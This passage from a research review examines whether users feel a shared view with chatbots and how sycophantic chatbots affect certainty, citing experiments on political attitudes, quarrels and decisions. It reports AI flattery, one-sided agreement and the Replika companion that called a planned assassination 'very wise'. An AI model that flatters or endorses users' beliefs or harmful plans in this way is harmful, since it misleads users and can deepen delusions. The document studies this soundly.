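Treating a chatbot *as if* it had a view may not be enough. A reader can feel that a character in a novel understands her, but she would hardly become more certain that Tom is hostile because the character would have agreed. If Nadia's sense of a common view is make-believe of this kind, she might still report it on a questionnaire, which would meet the lenient standard. But her memory and settled beliefs might not change, and the strict standard requires that they do.

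A chatbot's manner affects how much of a mind people see in it. In the first experiment in *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026), 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes with a warm, empathetic version of a chatbot, a factual version or the model's default. Those who got the warm version thought it more capable of feeling emotions, while the default scored much like the factual version. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment in more detail. Since the researchers assigned the versions at random and changed only the background instructions, a company could presumably make its users more or less inclined to see a mind in its product by rewriting a few lines of text.

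However, a chatbot's influence may not come from people seeing a mind in it. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of general-knowledge questions in which people's belief changes depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on how conscious they thought it was. This fits the idea that people use a chatbot as an instrument. But people can look up the answers to general-knowledge questions, and Festinger thought that people need agreement most when they have no such check, so the result might be different for Tom's silence.

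### A target known only from the user

It is easier to show that the conversation has a target, because Nadia and the chatbot are both writing about Tom. The definition doesn't require the partner to have met him. A friend who has never met Tom also knows him only from Nadia's account, and people often feel that such friends see a situation as they do.

Osler argues that chatbots often take the user's interpretation of events as the basis for the conversation, partly because they cannot check it. In one example, a user asks Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, how to get hold of a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude treats this as a difficult family situation and suggests talking to the mother or hiring a lawyer.

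The students in Cologne showed a recall bias only after hearing that Armin, who supposedly knew Michael, had recognised him from their description. Nadia's chatbot has no separate information about Tom, so it can neither recognise him from her description nor fail to. She therefore gets no sign that they are discussing different people, which may be enough for her to feel that they are discussing the same Tom. But she also doesn't get the confirmation that the Cologne students got.

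A chatbot has information about a film or a political candidate that did not come from the user, so it could disagree on a point of fact, and its agreement would look more like a second opinion. If this kind of confirmation matters, people should find it easier to share a view of a film with a chatbot than a view of a colleague.

### Reasons for talking to it

Not every use of a chatbot is suited to creating a shared reality. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula is not trying to see the world as the chatbot does. Someone who feeds it absurd opinions to see what it will say resembles the participants who exaggerated for entertainment, and the listener's attitude barely affected those participants' memories. Dohnány and colleagues report estimates that 2% to 24% of use is for companionship, emotional support or relationship advice, though they say these uses are not clearly distinct from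 others.

Nadia wants to know whether Tom was hostile, which is an epistemic motive. She may also want reassurance, and for that motive it matters whether people want to get along with a chatbot. Participants in the study by Pierucci and colleagues did not adapt their descriptions to a listener they did not want to talk to. If users regard a chatbot mainly as an authority, it may have as little effect on their memories as the company board member had on the students'.

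People seem less eager to connect with an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), students wrote shorter answers to personal questions if they thought their partner was an AI, which the researchers interpret as lower motivation. But people who ask a chatbot about their lives do have the other kind of motive, the wish to understand something.

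### Another view or a mirror

The remaining condition is that Nadia experiences a match between her view and the chatbot's. Sycophancy could undermine that experience. If Nadia suspects the chatbot would have agreed with whatever she wrote, its reply seems only to restate her own view in better prose. It no longer seems to express a view she could share, just as the mimicking boy's nodding didn't express a taste in music.

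If a user does not suspect flattery, theory implies that the illusion of a common view is enough for her to feel a shared reality, as it was for the newcomer in the laboratory until she learned the truth. The same flattering reply could therefore create that feeling in a trusting user but not in a suspicious one.

Mirroring is hard to notice from inside a single conversation. Nadia sees the chatbot's reply to the message she sent, but not how it would have replied to a different one. With a human friend she has other evidence, because she may remember the friend disagreeing with her about someone else or hear what the friend told Tom. The chatbot may also be agreeing with Tom's account of the same meeting, in a separate conversation that she can't see.

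Some evidence suggests that users are not suspicious enough. Dohnány and colleagues cite research in which people typically underestimated how sycophantic chatbots were. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) describes an experiment with a mental health chatbot based on GPT-3, an early language model. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot was caring, some that it had no motives, and some that it was trying to manipulate them into buying its service. Most of the "caring" group thought that it cared, and those in the "no motives" group thought that it didn't, although they had all used the same chatbot. Only 24% of those told that it was manipulative saw it as malicious.

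What people believe about a chatbot can therefore change how the same program seems to them, but they may not accept an unwelcome warning. Manipulating people to sell a service also differs from mirroring their opinions. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether users who are told that a chatbot mirrors them still feel that it shares their view, so the idea that suspicion breaks the effect is a prediction from theory. The study by Weaver and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that prediction, because people who knew that three emails were identical copies still judged the opinion in them to be more popular. Knowing that a chatbot tends to agree might likewise have little effect on how users respond to its next agreeable reply.

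### Closeness to a partner labelled as AI

Several experiments show how people feel towards an AI when they know that it is an AI. Kleinert and colleagues had 492 students at German universities answer a series of questions in an online chat and read a partner's answer to each. Researchers had collected the partners' answers beforehand, some from real students and some from PaLM 2, a Google language model, which had invented six student characters. Participants then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from separate to almost completely overlapping.

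When participants thought every partner was human, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students after discussing emotional topics (4.48 against 3.85). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, feelings and relationships, and people felt closer to partners who disclosed more. The researchers then told other participants that their partner was an AI, which was true for only some of them. Average closeness was 3.72 with this label and 4.17 with the human label, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The label's effect was not reliably larger for the AI's answers than for the real students' answers.

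Closeness still rose by about 1.0 point during the conversation under the AI label, compared with 1.2 points under the human one, so the AI label reduced the gain only a little. However, the experiment involved no agreement. The partner's answers were fixed in advance and did not respond to what the participant had written, and participants rated how close they felt to the partner, not whether the two of them saw something else the same way. If anything, the result shows that people can grow closer to an AI without any agreement from it.

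Telari and colleagues studied a case closer to Nadia's, because their chatbot did respond to what people told it. In their second experiment, with 158 people, deeper questions led people to disclose more. People who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive also felt closer to it. The warm version again produced the most closeness. But responsiveness here combines understanding, validation and care, so the experiment cannot show whether people felt that the chatbot agreed with them or only that it was kind.

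Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, studied similarity between users and chatbots. The researchers told participants that they were talking to AI, and that the study aimed to see whether they would get along with it if it were a real person. Each participant chatted with two versions of GPT-4 or GPT-4.1, then rated each on six statements, such as "I felt that we are similar" and "I felt that they understood me".

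| Versions of the chatbot | People analysed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious and calm | 89 | More anxious people felt a stronger connection to the anxious version (correlation 0.30) |
| Extroverted and introverted | 97 | More extroverted people felt a stronger connection to the extroverted version (0.28) |
| The participant's own personality and its opposite | 100 | People felt a stronger connection to the version like themselves (effect size 0.57) |

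In the experiment with tailored personalities, 64% of participants preferred the version that resembled them. This may partly reflect a preference for pleasant company, since the matching version also wrote more positive messages, and for an agreeable participant the opposite version was disagreeable. The anxiety experiment is harder to explain that way. The anxious chatbot was more negative, and participants on average preferred the calm one, yet anxious people liked the anxious one more than other people did.

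These participants felt they had something in common with a partner they knew to be artificial, even though its personality came from a set of instructions. The mirroring worked, and they apparently did not suspect it, since the stated purpose of the chats gave them no obvious reason to think one version was copying them. However, they shared a personality with the chatbot, and two extroverts can disagree completely about Tom. They were also asked to imagine the AI as a real person, which may have encouraged the as-if attitude that Osler describes, so the results may overstate what people feel without that suggestion.

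### Understanding the user, or agreeing with her

*On the Same Page* (Liang and Banks, 2025) is the study whose wording comes closest to shared reality. In it, 162 users pasted in part of a past ChatGPT conversation, either a successful or an unsuccessful one, and described how they and the AI seemed to understand the situation similarly and differently.

Liang and Banks grouped the answers into eight themes. Five appeared in descriptions of both similar and different understanding:

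- whether the AI grasped the user's words and intentions;
- whether the two had the same perspective, approach and goals;
- whether the conversation flowed;
- whether the result satisfied the user;
- whether the AI took account of the context.

The other three appeared only in descriptions of difference. They were a lack of human-like abilities, technical limits, and suspicion of the AI's answers.

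Most of this is closer to common ground than to shared reality. A user who said "I can use industry speak, and it understands what I mean" was describing successful communication, much like that between the scientist and the politician who both know what an IRB is. Satisfaction with the result is even further from a shared view, since people can also be satisfied with an appliance, which has no views.

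The exception is a common perspective, where users often noticed a gap. One wrote that their "unique perspective, emotional understanding, and personal context" differed from the AI's. When people did feel aligned, their examples tended to be about tasks, such as finding the most profitable price. This suggests that users find it easier to share a goal or a method with ChatGPT than an outlook. But Liang and Banks asked everyone to name a difference, which would have brought such gaps to mind, and they collected descriptions rather than ratings. The study therefore cannot show how common either experience is.

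Liang and Banks have since published a questionnaire on perceived shared understanding between people and AI. Giving the same people both this questionnaire and SR-T could help researchers distinguish a chatbot that seems to understand what Nadia means from one that seems to see Tom as she does. A high score on the questionnaire alone would not be evidence of a shared reality.

### Authority and company at once

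Osler gives the strongest argument that chatbots can make a private belief feel shared, and centers it on the case of Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas Day 2021, Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told police he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had discussed the plan with Sarai, a companion on the chatbot app Replika. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. It also called his plan "very wise" and told him he was well trained.

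Osler compares Sarai with two ordinary ways of supporting a belief. Chail might once have worked out his plan in a notebook, which would have stored his ideas but could not have approved of them. People also check with others whether what they perceive is real. Someone who hears ringing may ask her partner whether he hears it too, in case it is her tinnitus. In Osler's account, Sarai both helped develop the plan and responded as a companion who accepted Chail's picture of himself. This made his delusion feel "less like a private fantasy and more like a shared reality".

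On this view, chatbots combine technological authority with social affirmation. They seem objective because their fluent replies draw on a vast amount of human writing, and they talk like someone on the user's side. If so, a chatbot might seem to have both the kinship that the board member lacked and the expertise that an ordinary friend mostly lacks. It could then have more influence than either human partner.

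Osler explains how this could happen, but the evidence is a single extreme case. Doctors judged that Chail was psychotic, with delusions and auditory hallucinations, and nobody can know what he would have done without Sarai. Osler calls it speculative to suggest that the chatbot helped turn his belief into action. Osler also uses "shared reality" more broadly than Echterhoff and colleagues do, to mean the sense that the world is there for other people too. Osler measures neither that sense nor agreement about a particular target.

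Dohnány and colleagues give a psychiatric account of similar cases. They compare them to *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and each strengthens it in the other. With a chatbot, they propose, the process runs as follows:

1. A user voices a belief, such as a suspicion of her colleagues.
2. The chatbot endorses it, in the confident tone of a knowledgeable and caring companion.
3. The user becomes surer of the belief. She may also become more attached to the chatbot and more inclined to see it as human-like.
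4. Her next messages express the belief more strongly, and the chatbot adapts its replies to them.

The third step adds to Osler's argument by suggesting that a user's impression that a partner has a mind could grow along with the belief it supports. A user who at first treats the system as a tool might come to feel that it is a companion.

The researchers tested the loop by simulating 300 conversations about a troubling event at work. One copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played a user with a higher or lower level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six styles, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is evidence that the chatbot's replies follow the user's beliefs, but it shows little about how a person's beliefs would respond, because a language model played the user.

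Besides *folie à deux*, Dohnány and colleagues describe a "single-person echo chamber", in which users meet their own interpretations in amplified form. Both descriptions fit the same conversation, because the transcript would contain only one person's view, while the user might feel that there were two. But the loop could also run without that feeling. If Nadia treated the chatbot purely as an authority, its endorsement would still make her surer and her next message more emphatic. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that chatbots may come to influence people in general more by seeming impartial and well informed than through companionship.

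### The view that nobody is there

Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, doubts that a chatbot can give people a real sense of connection. He told Osmonbekov (*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 2026) that people do not get the sense of being known by another person because "in the end, there's nothing there".

Epley was commenting on an experiment with more than 12,000 French adults. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of them to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family, which could explain the loneliness regardless of how the chatbot's replies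 felt.

In a smaller experiment, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another student, texting a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Petrova's *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students showed it much less empathy in return. A third of the human pairs exchanged contact details, whereas few students kept talking to the chatbot after the study. However, the human pairs had met briefly in person, and a fellow student, unlike a chatbot, can invite someone to a party.

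These results are good evidence against treating chatbots as a substitute for friends. They are weaker evidence about shared reality, because loneliness depends on a person's relationships as a whole. Nadia could feel that a chatbot saw Tom exactly as she did and still be lonely, just as she could if she felt that way about a stranger on a train. People in the shorter experiments did report feeling understood by AI, so Epley's claim may also hold better for weeks of use than for a single evening. The feeling could fade as the novelty wears off, or as users notice how rarely the chatbot disagrees.

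A change in memory alone would also not show that a person feels a shared reality with an AI system. In *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans*, a social robot gave 120 people false information before a memory test, and this led to false memories. But people can also pick up errors from a misprinted guidebook without feeling that they share a view with it.

Researchers could test the disagreement between Osler and Epley with the hiring task that Masi and colleagues used. Every participant would see a partner make the same choices they did, and only the partner's description would vary. The table shows the SR-T scores that each of three ideas predicts.

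| What participants hear about the partner | If people just count matches | If an AI can seem to have a view of its own | If only a person can |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a person | High | High | High |
| It is an AI that chose before seeing the participant's choices | High | High | Low |
| It is an AI that tends to copy the participant's choices | High | Low | Low |

A later test of memory or belief would show whether a high score was accompanied by lasting change. The AI that chose independently is the important comparison, because its agreement is evidence about the candidates. If this AI changed people's judgements as much as a human partner did but left SR-T low, people would have learned from it without feeling that they shared a view with it.

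## Does an agreeing chatbot make people more certain?

Researchers have not yet measured a felt shared reality with a chatbot, but they have measured how talking to one affects people's certainty. The results of three sets of experiments, with about 7,200 participants in total, seem to conflict. In two of them, people who talked to an agreeable chatbot became more convinced of their views than a comparison group. In the third, an ordinary chatbot mostly took people's side, but their decisions still moved away from their initial inclinations.

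### Talking about gun control

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were of that attitude. They then had a short conversation with GPT-4o and gave both ratings again. The researchers divided them among four versions of the chatbot:

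- one with instructions to validate and affirm the person's perspective;
- one with instructions to question the person's beliefs and offer other perspectives;
- one with no special instructions;
- one that talked about owning dogs and cats, as a control.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Rathje and colleagues report that questioning chatbots also lowered certainty. The chatbot without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

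A rise of four points would take someone from 70% to 74% certain. That is small, but it came from one brief conversation about a subject whose arguments most Americans have heard many times.

The control group also talked to a chatbot, so chatting with a machine does not by itself explain the rise. But that group talked about pets, and Heath and Gonzalez found that people can grow surer of an opinion just by explaining it. People who talked to the chatbot that had no instructions also explained their views on gun control, and their attitudes did not become reliably more extreme. Explaining is therefore unlikely to account for much of the rise in extremity, though it may have contributed more to the rise in certainty.

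The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 people and used models from three companies. An agreeable chatbot usually supplies facts on the user's side and also tells the user that she is right, and this experiment separated the two. Some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots gave facts, while others only validated the user's view or disagreed with it.

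When the chatbots presented facts, people ended up with more extreme attitudes after talking to the agreeing chatbot than the disagreeing one. Attitudes differed little between the two when the chatbots presented no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment of the conversation.

This is good evidence that warm words alone have little effect on a political opinion. A small effect could have gone undetected, though, because each of the five conditions had only about 240 people. Validation may also affect political opinions less than other beliefs. Someone who supports gun control has probably heard from her own side for years that she is right, whereas Nadia had told nobody about her suspicion of Tom.

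The sycophantic chatbots also raised participants' ratings of themselves relative to the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A few minutes of discussing immigration policy with a chatbot cannot have made anyone more intelligent or given them much evidence that they were. This result comes closest of any in these experiments to overconfidence in the strict sense, because nobody can check whether a person's certainty about an issue such as gun control is too high.

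People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to talk to them. They considered these chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Suspicion of flattery may weaken the effect of a chatbot's agreement, but these participants had little such suspicion.

### Being in the right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels, a subject much closer to Nadia's evening, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Their three experiments included 2,405 people in the United States.

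In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers picked four cases in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person in the story and rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right and how willing they would be to repair things, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

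In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they steered people towards ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, partly to spare them distress and partly so that their opinions had room to change.

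The table compares people who got the endorsing reply with people who got the disapproving one, in points on the seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a human or an AI label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

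People also apologised or admitted fault less often after an endorsing reply, in 50% of their messages compared with 75% after a disapproving one.

The live chat matters most because its participants had a stake in the answer. Based on the margin of error Cheng and colleagues report, ratings of being in the right had a standard deviation of roughly 1.6. The effect was therefore about 0.6 standard deviations, which means the average person with the endorsing chatbot felt more in the right than nearly three quarters of those with the disapproving one. The same calculation gives about 0.25 for willingness to repair. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, perhaps because people defend a stranger's behaviour less stubbornly than their own.

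Cheng and colleagues describe the first rating as conviction, but it differs from certainty as defined earlier. The scale runs from being in the wrong to being in the right, so it measures how people judge themselves rather than how sure they are of that judgment. Someone who chooses the middle may be completely sure that both sides were equally to blame. The experiments show that people judged themselves more favourably after the chatbot endorsed them. They probably also felt surer, but the rating doesn't measure that separately.

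### Approval compared with disapproval

None of these experiments had a neutral group. Cheng and colleagues say that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval, so they compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that took the other side. They did not include a group that had no chat.

In the live chat, people's ratings of how much they were in the right averaged about 5.2 with the endorsing chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one. These averages don't show the effect of endorsement alone, because nobody measured how people would have rated themselves without talking to a chatbot. The table shows three possibilities.

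| Average with no chat | Effect of endorsement | Effect of disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | +1.0 | none |
| 4.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5.2 | none | −1.0 |

All three fit the results equally well.

The gun-control experiment had a control group, so it gives some idea of which is most likely. Attitudes became 2.68 points more extreme with agreement and 2.28 points less extreme with disagreement, so agreement accounted for only a little over half of the almost five-point gap between the two chatbots. If quarrels work the same way, the middle row is closest to the truth, and endorsement raised the live-chat ratings by about half a point. But people may well respond differently to criticism of their own conduct than to criticism of their politics.

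A company choosing between an approving and a critical chatbot can still learn a good deal from these results about how its choice would affect users. But the results don't show whether Nadia would have been better off not asking.

### The same words from a person or a machine

In the first experiment on imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the reply. A warm, human-like style had no detectable effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not change the effect of endorsement on either. Rewriting an endorsing reply in a cooler style would probably not make it less persuasive.

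In the second experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told half of the participants that the replies came from another person. Because only the label differed, the experiment allows a more direct comparison between an AI's agreement and a human's than most others do.

When people believed a person had written the reply, they rated its quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the writer's competence 0.56 points more and integrity 1.09 points more, again on seven-point scales. But the label did not detectably change their verdict on the conflict, and endorsement had a similar effect under both labels.

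This does not fit well with the memory experiments, in which people took on more of a listener's view if they trusted that listener's judgement. Perhaps trust matters less when the partner says what the person would like to believe anyway. Endorsement did move people more if they considered the adviser objective. However, the researchers did not randomly assign that impression, and people may call an adviser objective because the adviser has just agreed with them.

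People seem to trust a chatbot more when it endorses their views. In the first and third experiments, people trusted the endorsing chatbot 6% to 9% more than the disapproving one and were 13% more willing to consult it again. Many described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Participants in the picture study also trusted their invented partners more when the partners' ratings resembled their own.

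The experiment doesn't establish that people respond to an AI exactly as they do to a person. With about 200 people in each of the four groups, it could easily have missed a change of a fifth in the effect of endorsement. The participants also read only one reply, about somebody else's quarrel, so they had little chance to feel that anyone saw their own life as they did. A human label might matter more in a long conversation about a real grievance.

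### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the group that the quarrel experiments lacked, people who talked to no chatbot. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten out of thirty tasks. These included sharing money with a stranger, splitting savings between a bank account and a fund, estimating a tax bill and naming a price for two bags of coffee. The researchers took the tasks from earlier work by Enke and others, so they could not pick ones that suited a particular result. Each task went as follows:

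1. The participant read about the decision and said which way she was leaning. When sharing money, for instance, she chose between "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount".
2. A computer assigned her to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots had the same instructions, except that the second was to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".
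3. If she had a chatbot, she talked to it for between two and a half and four minutes. A ready-made first message told it which way she was leaning.
4. She made her final decision and rated how certain she was.

The researchers then had another language model check the transcripts against a list of 201 considerations for and against the choices. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% favoured the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. Both chatbots also tended to flatter people and agree with them.

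If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favour, people who lean opposite ways should end up further apart. Without a chat, the average decisions of the two sides differed by 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, with each side moving roughly 0.1 towards the other. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.03 narrower than without a chat, which could be chance. The extra sycophancy therefore cancelled most of the narrowing but did not drive people further apart than they would have been without a chat.

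The figure of 0.22 probably overstates the narrowing slightly. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as voting or not voting. Someone who already favours voting cannot choose to vote even more, so any change of mind, even a random one, brings the two sides closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices for those three tasks, the narrowing fell to 0.13, which was still too large to be plausibly due to chance.

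Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect the gap. About 82% predicted that the gap would widen, and only 10% expected it to narrow by as much as it did. The survey defined sycophancy before asking for forecasts, which may have made them more pessimistic. Most of those who predicted a narrowing expected flattery to backfire, so that more of it would make people reconsider. But the gap narrowed less when the chatbot was more sycophantic.

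The most likely explanation is that the ordinary chatbot gave people useful information along with its support. Of the considerations it raised, 38% went against the user's leaning. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to it made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who had not. The gap narrowed more in conversations that contained more facts and a larger share of opposing considerations. It did not narrow more in longer conversations, which suggests that extra thinking time was not the cause. These comparisons between conversations are only correlations, though.

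The main limitation is that most people had little invested in their leanings. They had formed them a minute or two earlier, about unfamiliar problems worth a few dollars at most, whereas Nadia had been brooding on Tom's silence all day. Only 14% edited the ready-made first message, so in most conversations the chatbot was responding to an opinion in the researchers' words.

### Surer of the decision or of the first inclination

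The experiment measured certainty in two ways, with different results. People rated how certain they were that their final decision was close to the best one. They also rated how certain they were that the best decision was on their side of a dividing line. For example, someone who had sent a stranger more than $1.50 rated how certain she was that the right amount was above $1.50. The second measure better shows whether a chatbot strengthened the view people held before using it.

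Conlon and Schwardmann give the results of the second question in an appendix table. The variable is probably everyone's certainty that the "up" side (sending more, say) is right, although the table's note describes it as confidence in the direction a person was leaning. Without a chat, people who leaned up scored 0.80 standard deviations higher than people who leaned down, and there is no reason for one side to be so much more confident in its own leaning. On this reading, a lower score means less confidence for someone who leaned up and more for someone who leaned down.

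On that reading, the ordinary chatbot made people who leaned up slightly less sure of their leaning (by 0.07) and barely changed how sure the others were. The gap in certainty between the two sides narrowed by 0.07, or by 0.05 after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, and the adjusted figure could be due to chance. The more sycophantic chatbot made both sides surer of their first inclination, by 0.07 among those who leaned up and 0.05 among those who leaned down. This widened the gap by 0.12, a result that held after the same adjustment.

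The next table sets the measures side by side. All figures are in standard deviations, compared with no chat and before adjustment.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' decisions | −0.22 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Gap between the two sides' certainty | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Certainty about the final decision, tasks with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
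| Certainty about the final decision, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

Both chatbots made people more certain of their final decisions. People who used the ordinary chatbot also made smaller errors and moved somewhat away from their first inclination, so at least part of their added certainty seems justified. A researcher who saw only the rise in certainty might have attributed it to sycophancy.

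The more sycophantic chatbot is a clearer cause for concern. It made people more confident in their initial leaning even though their decisions ended up no further apart than without a chat, so measuring only decisions would have missed the effect. On the tasks with correct answers, it also raised certainty at least as much as the ordinary chatbot did. Its benefit to accuracy is doubtful because the reduction in errors shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04 after adjustment and could then be chance. This looks like the case in which Nadia becomes surer without being right more often. But the two chatbots' effects on accuracy did not differ reliably, so the evidence for worse calibration is only suggestive.

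### Why the results differ

The findings conflict much less when we compare similar chatbots. The chatbot without instructions did not make attitudes to gun control significantly more extreme, and the ordinary chatbot in the decision tasks drew people together. In both experiments, people were more certain when the chatbot was instructed to support them. But Batista and Griffiths found that when people were trying to discover a hidden rule, an ordinary chatbot's replies had effects like those of one-sided evidence.

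To compare the experiment's chatbots with those people actually use, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of these models raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The ordinary chatbot in the experiment was more sycophantic than about three quarters of them. The more sycophantic version, the one that strengthened people's first inclinations, exceeded them all. The researchers found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024.

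Cheng and colleagues got a less comforting result with a different test, which counted how often a model approves of what its user has done. The endorsing chatbot in their live chat approved no more often than commercial ones. The eleven models they tested took the poster's side in 51% of the forum cases where readers had blamed the poster. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot may give a fair list of reasons for and against a risky investment and still tell a user that she was right to walk out on her sister.

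The subject probably also matters because an ordinary chatbot can dilute its support with independent facts about taxes or share prices, but has hardly any about Tom. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 in the decision tasks that involved a moral choice and by 0.16 in the rest. That fits this explanation, but sharing three dollars with a stranger is not much like a quarrel, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

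The effects also look larger in the quarrel experiments because one chatbot approved of the user and the other disapproved. In the decision tasks, both chatbots favoured the user, one more than the other, and switching between them moved the average person's decision by only about 0.09 standard deviations. The live chat about a real conflict gave an effect of about 0.6. We cannot tell how much of this difference comes from the topic and how much from including a chatbot that disapproved.

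Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues both found that people liked agreeable chatbots better, and worry that companies will therefore make chatbots more agreeable. But participants in the decision tasks rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, although that difference was only marginally reliable. People may prefer agreement to criticism without wanting more agreement than chatbots already give them. However, these differences are tiny, and people may want more support after a quarrel than while estimating a tax bill.

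It is less clear whether users discount the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people have learned to expect it and discount it. Their evidence is that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 among people who use AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest. But frequent users might just be better at getting information out of a chatbot. Participants in the political experiments also called a flattering chatbot unbiased, which would not be expected of people who discount flattery.

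These studies allow only a rough comparison between AI and human partners because they measured different outcomes. Luus and Wells recorded how sure witnesses were of a face they had picked out, Pescetelli and colleagues recorded joint bets, and the chatbot experiments recorded attitudes, verdicts on a quarrel and decisions about money. A larger number in one study therefore does not mean that its partner was more convincing. The fairest comparison comes from the experiment that changed the label on the reply, which found no detectable difference between a person and an AI.

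All three sets of experiments also measured people's views immediately after a conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week study, but it examined how people approach their close relationships, not how certain they are. If Nadia talks to the chatbot about Tom every evening, the small rise in certainty from each conversation might add up, fade overnight or stop once the chatbot has nothing new to say.

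## Why certainty rises: evidence or company

After a conversation with an agreeable chatbot, Nadia went from 60% to 75% sure that Tom was hostile. At least four things could explain the increase. The chatbot may have given her reasons to think so, such as ways a silence can undermine a colleague. She may have felt that another mind had confirmed what she saw, which is social verification. The chatbot may have praised her instincts, so she now trusts her own judgement more in general. Or she may have persuaded herself by setting out her case.

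All four explanations could contribute in a single evening. Researchers can try to tell them apart by changing one feature of the conversation at a time, because each predicts a different result.

| Explanation | Certainty should rise when | Certainty should hardly rise when |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided information | The chatbot gives facts, examples or arguments for the view | It agrees but gives no reasons |
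| Social verification | The user feels that the chatbot has its own view and that it matches hers | She thinks it has no view, or is copying hers |
| Flattery | It praises her, even for something unrelated | It gives reasons without praise |
| Restating | She explains her view, even to a neutral listener | She only hears what the chatbot thinks |

One-sided information and social verification are the hardest explanations for rising certainty to separate. By Bayes' rule, an independent witness's agreement is evidence even to someone who feels nothing in common with the witness. Agreement without added reasons therefore isolates the social effect only if the partner has no information of its own, or if researchers also ask people whether they felt they shared a view with the partner.

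### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths work out what one-sided information would do to an ideal reasoner who has no interest in company or praise:

1. The reasoner sees some evidence and gives each possible explanation a probability.
2. She picks one explanation, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the chatbot.
3. The chatbot replies with an example of what one would see if that explanation were true.
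4. She takes the example for a fair sample of the world and revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule.

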